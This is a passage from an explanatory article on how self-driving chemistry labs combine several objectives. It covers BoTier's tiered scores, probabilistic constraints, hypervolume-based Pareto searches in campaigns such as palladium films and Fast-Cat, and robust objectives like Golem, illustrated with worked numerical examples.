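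A Chimera score depends on all the other experiments, through both the thresholds and the shifts. The software therefore can't easily apply it to a single predicted result. Haddadnia, Grashoff and Strieth-Kalthoff (2025), in *BoTier*, keep the ranking but use fixed thresholds:

Ξ = Σᵢ min(ψᵢ, tᵢ) × Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ H(ψⱼ − tⱼ).

Each ψ is an objective to maximize, t is its threshold, and H is a switch that equals 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With two objectives, the formula becomes

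Ξ = min(ψ₁, t₁) + H(ψ₁ − t₁) × min(ψ₂, t₂).

To score the five experiments above, let ψ₁ be the yield as a fraction and ψ₂ be 1 − cost/100, so the thresholds are 0.70 and 0.60. Experiments A to E then score 1.30, 1.30, 1.22, 0.95 and 0.69. The order is the same as Chimera's, except that A and B tie because BoTier's score stops rising once every threshold is met, whereas Chimera returns to the main objective. A chemist who values the extra seven percentage points of yield should set a higher threshold.

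Any objective that can be negative must be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or adjusted in a similar way, before it enters the formula, although Haddadnia and colleagues describe this rescaling as optional. If ψ₂ were minus the cost, a recipe that reached the yield threshold would have its cost subtracted from its score and could score worse than one that missed the threshold.

The switch and the minimum both have sharp corners, which get in the way of software that searches for the next experiment by following slopes. The code therefore uses smooth versions,

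H(x) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−kx)),

min(a, b) ≈ (ae^(−ka) + be^(−kb)) / (e^(−ka) + e^(−kb)),

where a larger k gives a sharper corner. With k = 100, a yield exactly at the threshold earns half the credit for low cost. One percentage point above the threshold earns 73% of it, three points above earns 95%, and one point below still earns 27%. Smoothing thus softens the harsh treatment of near misses like E. It also gives the optimizer a reason to go a little beyond the threshold.

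### Why predict-then-score helps

BoTier's thresholds are fixed and its formulas are smooth, so it can use predict-then-score, which models the properties separately and computes the score from the predictions. Some objectives then need no model, because the cost of the reagents follows from the recipe and the temperature is a setting. A surrogate trained on the combined score would have to learn both from data. Each property is also likely to vary more smoothly than the score, which jumps when the yield crosses its threshold.

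The software handles uncertainty by drawing many possible results from the models, scoring each one and averaging the scores. Suppose a recipe that costs €40 has a predicted yield of 68%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Scoring the average prediction gives 0.68, because 68% is below the 70% threshold. But there is a 31% chance that the yield reaches the threshold and the recipe also gets the 0.60 for cost. The average score is therefore 0.86, which better reflects how promising the recipe is. In a campaign, the software averages the improvement over the best score so far in the same way.

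### How BoTier performed

Haddadnia and colleagues tested BoTier on four mathematical problems and four emulated chemistry problems, repeating each campaign 50 times with a limit of 50 experiments. On the mathematical problems, BoTier met the thresholds in fewer experiments than Chimera, even when both used score-then-predict. Using predict-then-score reduced the number further in every case, including problems where every objective had to be measured. The researchers had not expected the improvement on those problems, and suggest that two separate patterns are easier to learn than one complicated one.

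They also tested Walker's penalty with predict-then-score. This combination often took more experiments than BoTier to meet the top-ranked thresholds, but about as many to meet all of them. The ranking therefore matters most when a campaign may end early, while using separate models helped throughout.

The most demanding chemistry problem was another Suzuki coupling. It required a yield of at least 65%, a reagent cost of at most €3,500 and a temperature of at most 85 °C, in that order of priority. The palladium catalyst costs €131,700 per mole, so each extra mol% adds about €1,317. Even with everything else at its minimum, the cost limit allows only about 1.9 mol% of catalyst, although the search range went up to 5 mol%.

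Only BoTier with predict-then-score met all three thresholds within the budget. Evenly spread experiments soon found high yields, but not at low cost and temperature. Chimera and expected hypervolume improvement, which searches for the whole set of trade-offs, also failed. Chimera ran only with score-then-predict, so its failure on this problem doesn't show which part of BoTier made the difference.

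The hypervolume method met the thresholds about as quickly as BoTier in an amine benzylation and an enzymatic reaction. The objectives hardly conflicted in these two problems, so a search for good trade-offs soon found conditions that met every threshold.

These "experiments" were predictions from models trained on existing laboratory data, so no robot tested the recipes. BoTier's designers ran the comparison, and one of their two measures was BoTier's own score. The other measure, the number of experiments needed to meet the thresholds, is fairer, but it still assumes that the goal is to meet those thresholds in that order. For the mathematical problems, they chose thresholds that were "challenging, but solvable", but a laboratory rarely knows beforehand whether its own thresholds can be met.

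### Results just past the limit

If a limit prevents a better score, the best permitted result lies close to that limit. In the four runs where Walker and colleagues found mixtures within their limits, the best mixtures contained 90.5%, 90.6%, 90.9% and 90.6% useful product, and the minimum allowed was 90%. Repeated measurements in that reactor differed only slightly, so the clustering near 90% mainly reflects the chemistry.

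Such clustering is a problem when measurements are noisy. Repeated yields in Christensen and colleagues' laboratory had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 percentage points. Suppose the minimum yield is 70%, the standard deviation is 2 points and several cheap recipes have a true yield of 69%. Each has a 31% chance of measuring at 70% or more. If the robot tries five of them, the chance that at least one appears to pass is 84%. That recipe then ranks above more expensive ones that really do pass, and it may be reported as the best.

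A limit protects only the property it applies to. In the run without limits, unreacted C60 rose to 31.8% because nothing in the score counted against it. In the run that minimized the ratio of single to double additions, molecules with three side groups made up 15.7% of the best-scoring mixture. The 90% requirement limited their share indirectly, because the fractions add up to 100%, but the soft penalty weakened that protection. It makes sense to measure properties that nobody expects to change, and to add a limit if one starts to drift.

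### Requiring a probability

A probabilistic constraint deals with the noise by demanding confidence that a condition meets its limit. Gelbart and colleagues write it as

Pr(C(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where C(x) means that condition x meets the limit and δ is the risk that the researchers accept. A surrogate for the constrained property supplies the probability.

Suppose the goal is the lowest cost with a yield of at least 70%, δ is 5%, and the cheapest recipe accepted so far costs €40. Two new recipes each have a predicted yield with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

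| | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €30 | €34 |
| Predicted yield | 71% | 74% |
| Chance of at least 70% | 69% | 98% |
| Saving × chance | €6.9 | €5.9 |

P looks acceptable if the software compares only its predicted yield with the limit. Under the probabilistic constraint, the campaign could recommend Q but not P. A recipe with this much uncertainty needs a predicted yield of at least 73.3% to meet the constraint.

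P may still be the next experiment because it might save more. Gelbart and colleagues choose the next experiment by multiplying the expected improvement by the chance of meeting the constraint. The last row of the table shows this product. If each new reading has a standard deviation of 2 points and the average stays at 71%, the robot needs about ten more readings before the chance that P meets the constraint reaches 95%. Accepting a recipe with a larger margin often takes fewer readings than proving that a narrow margin is enough.

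If no condition yet meets the constraint with enough confidence, the method ignores cost and looks for the one most likely to meet it. Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Optimization Under Unknown Constraints*, had already estimated such probabilities with Gaussian processes. They pointed out that a result that violates the constraint can still be useful because it may improve the model of the objective.

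The chance of violating at least one of several constraints is higher than the chance of violating any particular one. If three independent constraints each have at least a 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three can be as low as 86%. Gelbart and colleagues set a separate confidence level for each constraint, but note that researchers could instead set one for meeting all of them together.

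Their tests tuned computer programs, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the probabilities would be in a laboratory. The calculation also assumes that the surrogate's mean and standard deviation are accurate. If a by-product adds three points to every yield reading, a recipe with a true yield of 71% looks like Q, and one with a true yield of 69% can look nearly as safe.

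## Searching for the whole set of trade-offs

Researchers have to set weights, limits and rankings in advance. A chemist who wants to coat plastics with metal may not be able to set a temperature limit, because each plastic tolerates a different temperature and nobody has chosen the plastic yet. Researchers can instead search for all the good compromises and choose between them afterwards.

Searching for the whole set of trade-offs requires a rule for discarding results that nobody would choose. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. When higher is better, (2, 2) dominates (2, 1.5) but not (3, 1), which is better on the first objective. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates. It includes any balanced results that a weighted sum would miss.

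### Hypervolume

To improve a front, the software needs a measure of the front's quality, usually its hypervolume. The researchers first pick a reference point, which combines the worst values of each objective that would still interest them. With two objectives, each result dominates the rectangle between it and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

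With results at (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) and the reference point at (0, 0), the covered area is three units wide up to a height of 1, two units wide between heights 1 and 2, and one unit wide between heights 2 and 3. The hypervolume is therefore 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A fourth result at (2.5, 1.5) would widen the middle strip by 0.5 over half its height, adding 0.25. A result at (2, 1.5) would add nothing, because the rectangle of (2, 2) already covers it.

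Before an experiment, nobody knows where its result will fall. Expected hypervolume improvement averages the gain over the outcomes that the surrogate models predict:

EHVI(x) = E[HV(P ∪ {f(x)}) − HV(P)],

where P is the current front, f(x) is the uncertain result at condition x, HV is the hypervolume and E is the average. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to give (2.5, 1.5) or (1.5, 1.5). Its average prediction, (2, 1.5), would add nothing, but its expected improvement is 0.125 because half the time it adds 0.25.

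A robot that processes several samples at once needs several conditions per turn. The batch form rates a group of candidates by the area they would jointly add. Results at (2.5, 1.5) and (2.4, 1.5) would add 0.25 and 0.20 separately but only 0.25 together, because the first dominates the second. The pair (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) would add 0.50, so the batch form tends to spread experiments along the front. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2020) made this calculation practical for small batches. The amount of computation grows quickly with batch size, from 15 combinations of overlapping boxes for four candidates to 255 for eight.

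Noise can make a condition look good enough to be on the front when it isn't. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2021) presents a noisy form of the method that also treats the current front as uncertain. It draws many plausible sets of true values for the conditions already tested, works out the front for each set, and averages the improvement over all of them. On a test problem with noise equal to 5% of each objective's range, the noisy form spread points out along the front, while the ordinary method bunched them together. The noisy form also scales much better to large batches.

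### Palladium films for heat-sensitive plastics

In *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* (2022), MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues used the batch method, with a batch size of one, on the thin-film robot Ada. They made palladium films by combustion synthesis, in which a palladium salt and a fuel react when heated and leave a metal coating. Higher temperatures usually give more conductive films but rule out coating many plastics. Earlier work with this technique had needed 250 °C.

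Ada varied the blend of two fuels, the fuel-to-oxidizer ratio, the solution's concentration and the oven temperature (180 to 280 °C). The objectives were high conductivity and low oven temperature. Temperature is a setting, so only conductivity needed measuring. A probe recorded conductance at 97 points on each film, an X-ray instrument estimated the thickness at the same points, and the optimizer received the mean conductivity. MacLeod and colleagues gave each value an uncertainty of 20%, roughly the repeatability of the experiment.

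The researchers ran four campaigns totaling 253 experiments, at about two samples an hour. They picked the first eight conditions in each campaign by hand, and the algorithm then chose more than 50 others. Every campaign found a front on which conductivity rose with temperature. Below 200 °C, conductive films needed a fuel that was mostly acetylacetone, while at higher temperatures blends rich in glycine also reached the front. A campaign with a single temperature limit could easily have missed that difference.

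Ada had dried droplets on glass, which gives uneven films and doesn't work for large areas. The researchers therefore took three recipes from the front and sprayed them onto hot glass, making three samples of each. At 191 °C the films had a conductivity of 1.1 × 10⁵ siemens per metre, about 1% of solid palladium's. At 226 °C they reached 2.0 × 10⁶, at the lower end of the range for films made by sputtering, which requires a vacuum. The thickness varied by less than 5% across the middle of each film. The trade-off also held for this different coating method. That is better evidence for the trade-off than the agreement between the four campaigns, which all used the same droplets and measurements.

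In noise-free simulations built from the data, fewer than 100 experiments chosen by the algorithm beat 10,000 random ones. Realistic noise reduced the advantage but didn't remove it.

### What the researchers still decide

Hypervolume has no explicit weights, but its ranking of candidates still depends on the researchers' choices. The table shows how much hypervolume each of two candidates would add to the earlier front of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3).

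| | Candidate at (2.5, 1.5) | Candidate at (3.4, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point at (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| First objective in units half as large | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Reference point at (0, −1) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Reference point at (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| First objective squared | 1.13 | 1.28 |

Changing the units doubles both gains but doesn't change their order, provided the reference point is converted too. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) gives this as a general property. It is an advantage over a weighted sum, where switching from hours to minutes can change which option scores highest.

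Moving the reference point changes the order. A distant reference point makes the ends of the front more valuable, because an extreme result then dominates a longer strip. Moving it can also reverse a comparison between two finished sets of results. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which one set beats another 44 to 40 but loses 48 to 49 after the reference point moves.

A common rule is to put the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front, for example by a tenth of the range of each objective. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes this rule and warns that any result outside the reference point is not counted. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) reports no consensus on where to put the point when nobody has a clear preference.

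MacLeod and colleagues set their reference point at 280 °C, the top of the oven's range, and at 5% of the highest conductivity measured so far. Tying the second value to measurements meant they didn't have to guess what conductivity to expect, and films across a wide range of conductivities could count. But as with Chimera's relative tolerances, one very conductive film raises the minimum for all the others.

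A non-linear transformation can matter just as much. Suppose the front contains one film, made at 226 °C with a conductivity of 2.0 × 10⁶, and the reference point is at 280 °C and 1.0 × 10⁵. One candidate would give a film at 191 °C with a conductivity of 1.1 × 10⁵. Another would raise the existing film's conductivity by 5% at the same temperature. On a linear scale, the 5% improvement adds about 15 times as much hypervolume as the low-temperature film. With the logarithm of conductivity, the low-temperature film adds about 27% more than the improvement. The logarithm is the better choice for someone who needs to coat a heat-sensitive plastic.

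The researchers also choose the objectives, and adding one can do harm. Suppose a reaction makes only two products and a chemist asks for high selectivity towards both. The two selectivities add up to 1, so raising one always lowers the other. No result can then dominate a result with a different selectivity, and nearly every experiment ends up on the front, however low its yield.

### Catalysts that can make either product

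Hydroformylation, for example, turns an olefin into a linear or branched aldehyde, and the two have different uses. Which one forms depends on the ligand attached to the rhodium catalyst and on conditions such as temperature and pressure. A self-driving laboratory called Fast-Cat maps the yield and selectivity that a given ligand can reach.

NC State's *AI-Driven Lab Speeds Catalysis Research*, a 2024 press release, reports that Fast-Cat ran 60 experiments over five days for each of six ligands from the literature. A manager at Eastman, the chemical company that funded the work, said that the range of reachable yields and selectivities more than doubled for each ligand. A front is a good way to evaluate ligands because their usefulness depends on what they can do across many conditions, and a single best yield would leave out most of those results.

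The settings took some tuning. Orouji, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Pareto-front mapping of homogeneous catalytic reactions*, ran simulated campaigns on a model trained on data from the group's reactor. They searched for linear and branched products in separate campaigns of 60 experiments, which avoids the problem of two selectivities that add up to 1. They also rejected any proposed experiment whose predicted selectivity S was too low:

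S ≥ threshold × (S_max − S_min) + S_min,

where S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest selectivities so far. If these are 0.8 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.75, a new experiment needs a predicted selectivity of at least 0.7. The software makes an exception if it can't find such an experiment after two attempts.

Orouji and colleagues needed this filter because high yields are easier to reach in this reaction than extreme selectivities. When the software considered more candidates per turn, the noisy hypervolume method increasingly chose high-yield conditions, since these added area too. A higher threshold gave a wider range of selectivities but lower yields. They chose 0.75 because industry prefers yields above 70%, so a preference between yield and selectivity affected the search before anyone saw a front.

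A successor, Flex-Cat, also chooses the ligand. According to NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, it ran 680 experiments with 16 ligands in 2026. One campaign targeted the branched product, another targeted the linear product, and the third was a search for ligands that can switch between them when conditions change. The last goal concerns a ligand's behaviour over several experiments, so a single result can't show whether a ligand meets it. Flex-Cat found such ligands, and catalyst activity improved more than 2.5-fold over the study. The team checked the best candidates in reactors with ten times the volume.

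### One flow platform, several kinds of objective

RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost platform for optimizing reactions, has used both single scores and Pareto methods. The table shows four of the six case studies from 2026 that Pilon, Savino and colleagues describe in *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*.

| Reaction | Objectives | Method | Initial + later experiments | Selected result | Result at larger scale |
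|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a trifluoromethyl group | High yield and short reaction time | Weighted 9:1 | 15 + 35 | 71% yield in 2 minutes | 70% yield |
| Adding one alkyl group to a pyridine | More single addition, less double addition | Expected hypervolume improvement | 19 + 38 | 58% yield, 94% selectivity | 42% yield, 94% selectivity |
| Replacing hydrogen with deuterium | Yield and conversion | Noisy hypervolume method | 7 + 30 | 70 ± 10% yield, 71% deuterium | 52% yield, 64% deuterium |
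| Light-driven cycloaddition | Yield and two measures of the product's three-dimensional form | Random weights, plus a search on each objective | 8 + four batches | Over 99% yield, 1:1.4 and over 99% | 80% yield, 1:1.5 and 97% |

In the last row, the ratio compares two forms of the product that differ in shape, and the final percentage is the excess of one mirror image over the other. Software can also search for a front by drawing new random weights for each candidate, so that it aims at many different compromises over a campaign. Here it applied the weights to Chebyshev scores.

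The deuterium campaign used a cheap but noisy home-made Raman spectrometer. Pilon and colleagues measured how its error changed with concentration and included that error in the surrogate model, so the optimizer gave less weight to the noisier readings.

Yields in the three Pareto campaigns fell at larger scale, while selectivity held up well in two of them. Some of the loss probably comes from purification, because most of the larger-scale figures are for isolated product. Still, the points on a small-scale front are likely to move at larger scale, so it makes sense to test more than one of them at the intended scale before choosing.

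The cycloaddition also shows that someone still has to choose among the trade-offs. The selected recipe had a higher yield than the published one in the small reactor, over 99% compared with 88%, but its ratio of forms was 1:1.4 instead of 1:2. Whether the selected recipe is an improvement depends on how much the ratio matters to the chemist.

### Does a Pareto search remove the need for weights?

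Groups have moved from single scores to Pareto methods partly to avoid setting weights. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* describes one group that first combined yield and cost into one objective and later switched to multi-objective optimization. MacLeod and colleagues say that their approach removes the need to state preferences before the experiment, which is useful when the same data will serve several users. A manufacturer whose plastic survives 200 °C and one whose plastic survives 230 °C can use the same Pareto front for palladium without either running a new campaign.

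But each manufacturer still has to choose a film. Pareto search postpones that choice until the researchers can see what each option gives up, and people can then help to choose from the front. It is much easier to decide whether a tenfold gain in conductivity is worth 35 °C than to decide in advance how much conductivity each degree is worth.

Some preferences also influence the search early, because the reference point, the scale and Orouji's filter all affect which experiments are run. An objective can also contain a weight. *Frugal Sampling Strategies for Navigating Complex Reaction Spaces* describes a multi-objective search for high yield, high cost-penalized yield and little leftover starting material. A cost penalty needs an exchange rate between cost and yield, so this search still used a weight. When the chemists wanted cheaper recipes in the next round, they lowered the permitted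 amount of catalyst from 2–4 mol% to 0.5–2 mol%, which expressed the preference directly and was easier to understand than a new weight.

A more serious objection is that measurement errors can distort the front, and adding objectives doesn't correct them. Suppose an artefact makes the result at (2, 2) look like (2, 3.5). The false result then dominates the real one at (1, 3), which disappears from the front, so the researchers lose a real option as well as gaining a false one.

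The palladium campaigns had a mild version of this problem. Dried droplets often leave uneven films, so the software excluded points with zero conductance before averaging the rest. This is reasonable for estimating the metal's conductivity, but a film with bare patches could score as well as a complete one, and the front would not show the difference. The uniform sprayed films were therefore an important check.

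Finally, searching for the whole front can waste experiments. If the plastic is known to fail above 200 °C, a search that covers temperatures up to 280 °C will make some useless films. Those films may still improve the surrogate's predictions about the fuels, but experiments below 200 °C would usually improve them more. Moving the reference point to 200 °C fixes this by, in effect, setting a temperature limit. Searching for the whole front was also too slow in the simulated Suzuki coupling where BoTier met all three thresholds.

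Low, Vissol-Gaudin and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping pareto fronts for efficient multi-objective materials discovery*, found a different kind of waste in simulations, including one based on the palladium data. The noisy hypervolume method reached the front within about 20 rounds of eight experiments, but many of its experiments fell far from the front, even late in the campaign. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of good conditions and combines and alters them to create new ones, approached the front more slowly but kept more of its experiments near it. Its hypervolume was still lower, because a few results at the ends of a front can cover most of the area. Hypervolume therefore gives little indication of how many near-optimal recipes a method has found, which matters to a researcher who wants alternatives in case the best recipe fails for another reason.

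This doesn't make the evolutionary algorithm the better choice for most laboratories. It couldn't reach the front within 100 experiments, and Low and colleagues note that materials campaigns usually have fewer than that.

### When there are five objectives

Dominance becomes less informative as researchers add objectives. If a laboratory runs 60 random experiments and the objectives are unrelated, on average about 5 of the results lie on the front with two objectives, 12 with three and 31 with five. With five objectives, more than half of the experiments count as optimal, so the front hardly narrows the options for a person who has to choose from it.

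Adding objectives also makes the reference point harder to beat. If a result has an even chance of beating it on each objective, a quarter of results add hypervolume with two objectives, but only 3% do with five. Early in a campaign, the optimizer may therefore have almost no information about which direction is better. Computing the hypervolume also takes much longer with more objectives.

*Novelty-aware evolutionary Bayesian optimisation for multi-objective discovery science* (Aqeeli, Leelawat and Shorthouse, 2026) tests the noisy hypervolume method on ten mathematical problems, with 18 initial points and 12 batches of eight. It compares the method with hybrids in which an evolutionary algorithm proposes extra candidates and the hypervolume method picks the batch from the combined pool. One of these evolutionary algorithms spreads its candidates over different directions so that every type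 of compromise is represented.

On simple problems with two objectives, the extra candidates made little difference. On the problem with five, the hybrid reached more than five times the hypervolume of the original method. That ratio exaggerates the gain on each objective, because being 38% further from the reference point on all five is enough to multiply the hypervolume by five. But the original method did perform poorly, and in a separate test of noise on the same problem it failed to increase the hypervolume at all. Random weights did no better, reaching about a seventh of the hybrid's hypervolume.

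The hybrid could still fill a batch with near-duplicates. Aqeeli and colleagues therefore added a novelty score, which favours conditions far from those already in the batch, and gave it 30% of the weight. On three constrained problems, the number of batches that failed to improve the front fell from 2.37 to 1.67 per campaign, and the final hypervolume rose by 12.9%. In a laboratory, each wasted batch would use up reagents and instrument time.

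They also replayed campaigns on four sets of experimental data, including a Suzuki coupling and a drug screen in which each of five cancer cell lines was a separate objective. The version with novelty had the highest average hypervolume on three of the four. A replay can only return results that have already been measured, so it doesn't test how the method handles new conditions. The benefit also depends on the number of inputs. When Aqeeli and colleagues described each condition with more and more variables, as chemists do when they represent molecules by long lists of properties, the hybrid without novelty spread its experiments too thinly and eventually did worse than the original hypervolume method.

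## Rewarding conditions that tolerate variation

Experimental conditions can rarely be repeated exactly, because heaters drift, pumps deliver slightly too much, and ovens differ between laboratories. The objectives described so far do not account for this variation. The highest reading in a campaign may come from a narrow peak, where a small error in the settings ruins the result.

Suppose a heater holds its set temperature half the time and runs 2 °C too hot or 2 °C too cold a quarter of the time each. Recipe A yields 95% at the set temperature and 60% when the heater is off by 2 °C in either direction. Recipe B yields 85% and 82% under the same conditions. Over many runs, A averages 77.5% and B averages 83.5%, so the recipe with the best single reading makes less product. A would have the higher average if the heater held its set temperature more than about 69% of the time.

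A robust objective builds this into the score by rating a condition on its expected or worst result under realistic variation.

### Errors in the settings and errors in the reading

An error in the heater changes the product itself, so averaging repeated readings can't recover product lost because the heater ran hot. Averaging does reduce random detector error, which changes only the number that the software receives.

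An ordinary surrogate model doesn't separate measurement noise from variation between samples. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list measurement uncertainty, differences between samples, instrument fluctuations and errors in automated analysis as possible parts of a single noise term. Measuring one sample repeatedly, and also measuring several samples made with the same settings, can separate the two. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for repeated readings of one sample and 3 points for single readings of separate samples. Variances from independent sources add, so making the samples contributes a standard deviation of √(3² − 1²), or about 2.8 points.

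Repeats only reveal variation present in the laboratory. A group with an excellent thermostat can make recipe A ten times, get 95% each time and conclude that it is reliable, but the yield can fall when a factory with looser temperature control adopts it. Aldeghi and colleagues therefore consider two situations, one where the settings vary during the campaign and one where they vary only later. In the second case, researchers have to specify how large the future errors will be. They can then use the campaign's other experiments to see how quickly the yield falls as the temperature moves away from its set point.

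### How Golem calculates a robust score

Golem, the software that Aldeghi and colleagues built, uses those other experiments. It replaces the ordinary result f(x) with its average over the likely errors δ:

g(x) = E[f(x + δ)] = ∫ f(x + δ) p(δ) dδ,

where p(δ) describes how likely each error is. For most response surfaces and error distributions this integral has no exact solution, and approximating it numerically becomes slow when there are many settings. Golem avoids the problem as follows:

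1. The researchers state p(δ) for each uncertain setting. The distribution can have hard limits, since a dispenser can't deliver a negative volume.
2. The software fits a regression tree to the results so far. A tree cuts the range of settings into rectangular tiles and predicts one constant value for each tile.
3. For each tested condition, it calculates the probability that the actual settings fall in each tile.
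4. It averages the tiles' values, using those probabilities as weights.
5. It passes the robust scores to an optimizer, which chooses the next experiment. Every score is recalculated when the new result arrives.

In symbols, step 4 is

g(x) ≈ Σ fₘ × P(x + δ falls in tile m).

If the errors in different settings are independent, the probability that the actual settings fall within a tile is a product with one factor per setting. Each factor is F(upper edge) − F(lower edge), where F is the cumulative distribution function of that setting's actual value.

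The table shows a worked example for a tree whose only setting is temperature. The heater's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| Tile | Predicted yield | Probability when aiming for 80 °C | Probability when aiming for 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 79 °C | 60% | 30.9% | 0% |
| 79–81 °C | 95% | 38.3% | 0% |
| 81–96 °C | 60% | 30.9% | 2.3% |
| 96–104 °C | 85% | 0% | 95.4% |
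| Above 104 °C | 70% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Robust score | | 73.4% | 84.1% |

The tree predicts the highest yield at 80 °C, but the robust score is highest at 100 °C. A single tree is crude, so Golem can also average over a forest. Aldeghi and colleagues recommend 20 to 50 trees when there are more than two settings.

### Golem's tests

The first test used 64 evenly spaced points on each of eight mathematical surfaces. Golem's best-rated point was close to the true robust optimum on all eight. The rank correlation between its model and the true robust objective was at least 0.9 on seven surfaces and about 0.8 on the eighth. It was lower there because Golem has no data from outside the tested range. For example, if the tested range for a volume ends at 5 mL, a dispenser set to 5 mL may deliver 5.1 mL, which no experiment has tested. Testing a slightly wider range than the final recipe allows reduces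 this problem.

Aldeghi and colleagues then ran six search methods with and without Golem, repeating each campaign 50 times. When the settings were exact during the campaign and would vary only later, three Bayesian optimizers and a grid search found robust conditions faster with Golem on all eight surfaces. A genetic algorithm and random search benefited on only half. When the settings also varied during the campaign, each result came from settings slightly different from the recorded ones, which makes the surface harder to learn. Golem still helped in most cases and never did harm, but some of the gains were smaller.

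In one chemical experiment, a robot draws a sample into a liquid chromatograph, and the peak area measures how much of it reaches the detector. The best of 1,386 random combinations of six settings gave an area above 2,000. Golem estimated that an error in the tubing volume with a standard deviation of 10% of its range would reduce the average area to about 1,500, and that an error of 20% would reduce it to just over 1,000. Errors in the speed of the pushing step or the waiting time would have little effect. A laboratory can use these estimates to identify which part is worth replacing, even if it never optimizes for robustness.

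### Averages, penalties, worst cases and quantiles

An average can hide large swings between batches, and a manufacturer may care about those as much as about total output. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for spread. Dai, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design*, maximize

h(x) = ωf(x) − (1 − ω)σ²(x),

where f is the mean result, σ² is the variance of repeated results and ω is a weight between 0 and 1.

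A worst-case objective instead takes the lowest result within a chosen distance of the set point:

g(x) = min f(z), over all settings z near x.

A quantile objective, also called value-at-risk, takes the result that a condition reaches or exceeds with probability α:

VaR_α(x) = the largest z for which P(f(x + δ) ≥ z) ≥ α.

The table applies all of these to recipes A and B, and to recipe C, a reaction that never works.

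| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield at the set temperature | 95 | 85 | 0 |
| Yield 2 °C away | 60 | 82 | 0 |
| Average | 77.5 | 83.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 17.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mean minus variance, ω = 0.5 | −114.4 | 40.6 | 0 |
| Worst case | 60 | 82 | 0 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 60 | 82 | 0 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 95 | 85 | 0 |

B ranks first in most rows, but A ranks first by the quantile at α = 0.5. Half of A's runs reach 95%, and the quantile doesn't depend on how bad the other half are. For the same reason, a quantile at α = 0.9 would not reflect a disaster that happens in 5% of runs.

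The worst case, by contrast, ignores how rare a failure is. If B yielded 50% once in a thousand runs, A would have the better worst case. Aldeghi and colleagues note that worst-case objectives tend to be conservative and can select conditions with poor average performance. These objectives are better suited to limiting hazards than to optimizing yields. The plain average is usually the right choice for a process that will run thousands of times and whose product goes into one tank.

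### A reaction that never works is perfectly reproducible

Recipe C has no spread, so an optimizer that minimized only the standard deviation would choose it. Adding the mean to the objective doesn't necessarily prevent this. With ω = 0.5, C still scores higher than A, which averages 77.5%.

The result also depends on units, because variance has the units of yield squared. If the chemists keep the same weight but record yields as fractions instead of percentages, A scores 0.37, B scores 0.42 and C still scores 0, so A moves ahead of C. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this problem, but a large enough multiple still puts C ahead of A.

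A safer rule is to set a minimum for average performance and reduce the spread only among conditions that meet it. Aldeghi and colleagues did this in simulated campaigns on the chromatograph, with random errors in two of the six settings. They required an expected peak area above 1,000 and then minimized its standard deviation, using Chimera to rank the two goals. They needed this minimum because the spread grew with the expected area, and the most consistent settings delivered almost no sample.

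With an optimizer called Gryffin, the campaigns met the minimum after fewer than 50 experiments on average. But the expected area was itself an estimate, and in 10 of 50 campaigns the final settings had a true average below 1,000. Aldeghi and colleagues then required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to exceed the minimum:

E[area] − 1.96 × (uncertainty of E[area]) > 1,000.

All 50 campaigns then ended with settings that truly met it.

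A reproducibility score can also reward luck. If a condition's results have a standard deviation of 5 points, two repeats will still land within 1 point of each other about 11% of the time. If a campaign tests 20 such conditions twice each, there is a 91% chance that at least one will look almost perfectly reproducible, and a variance penalty will favour it.

More repeats reduce this risk but leave fewer experiments for new conditions. Dai and colleagues let the number depend on the noise:

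n = σ²(x) / R², rounded up,

so that the variance of each average is at most R². Their theory suggests setting R² to σ²ₘₐₓ(√B + 1)/(B − 1), where B is the number of experiments that fit in one round and σ²ₘₐₓ is the highest variance of any condition. With 100 places per round, the noisiest condition gets nine repeats, and one with a third of its variance gets three. If the variance is unknown, the software uses a cautious upper estimate, so poorly understood conditions get extra repeats.

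They tested the rule on models fitted to real plant-growth experiments, in which acidity and ammonium concentration affected leaf area. With the rule, they found better growing conditions than with a fixed number of repeats, both for the mean alone and for the mean minus variance. In a separate mathematical test, five repeats per condition gave faster progress early on, but 20 gave better final results. Instrument noise also adds to σ², so a variance penalty can lower the score of a good condition simply because the detector is noisier there.

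### Robustness with several objectives

Quantiles are harder to use with several objectives. Suppose 90% of batches are strong enough and 90% are pure enough. If no batch fails both requirements, only 80% meet both. Calculating a separate quantile for each property can therefore make a recipe look safer than it is.

In *Robust Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Under Input Noise*, Daulton, Cakmak and colleagues (2022) instead look for sets of values, one per objective, that a condition reaches all at once with probability α. A single condition has many such sets, for example high strength with modest purity or the reverse. The best sets across all conditions form a robust version of the Pareto front.

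Calculating this front directly is slow, so they use a Chebyshev score. With two objectives measured upwards from a reference point, the score is

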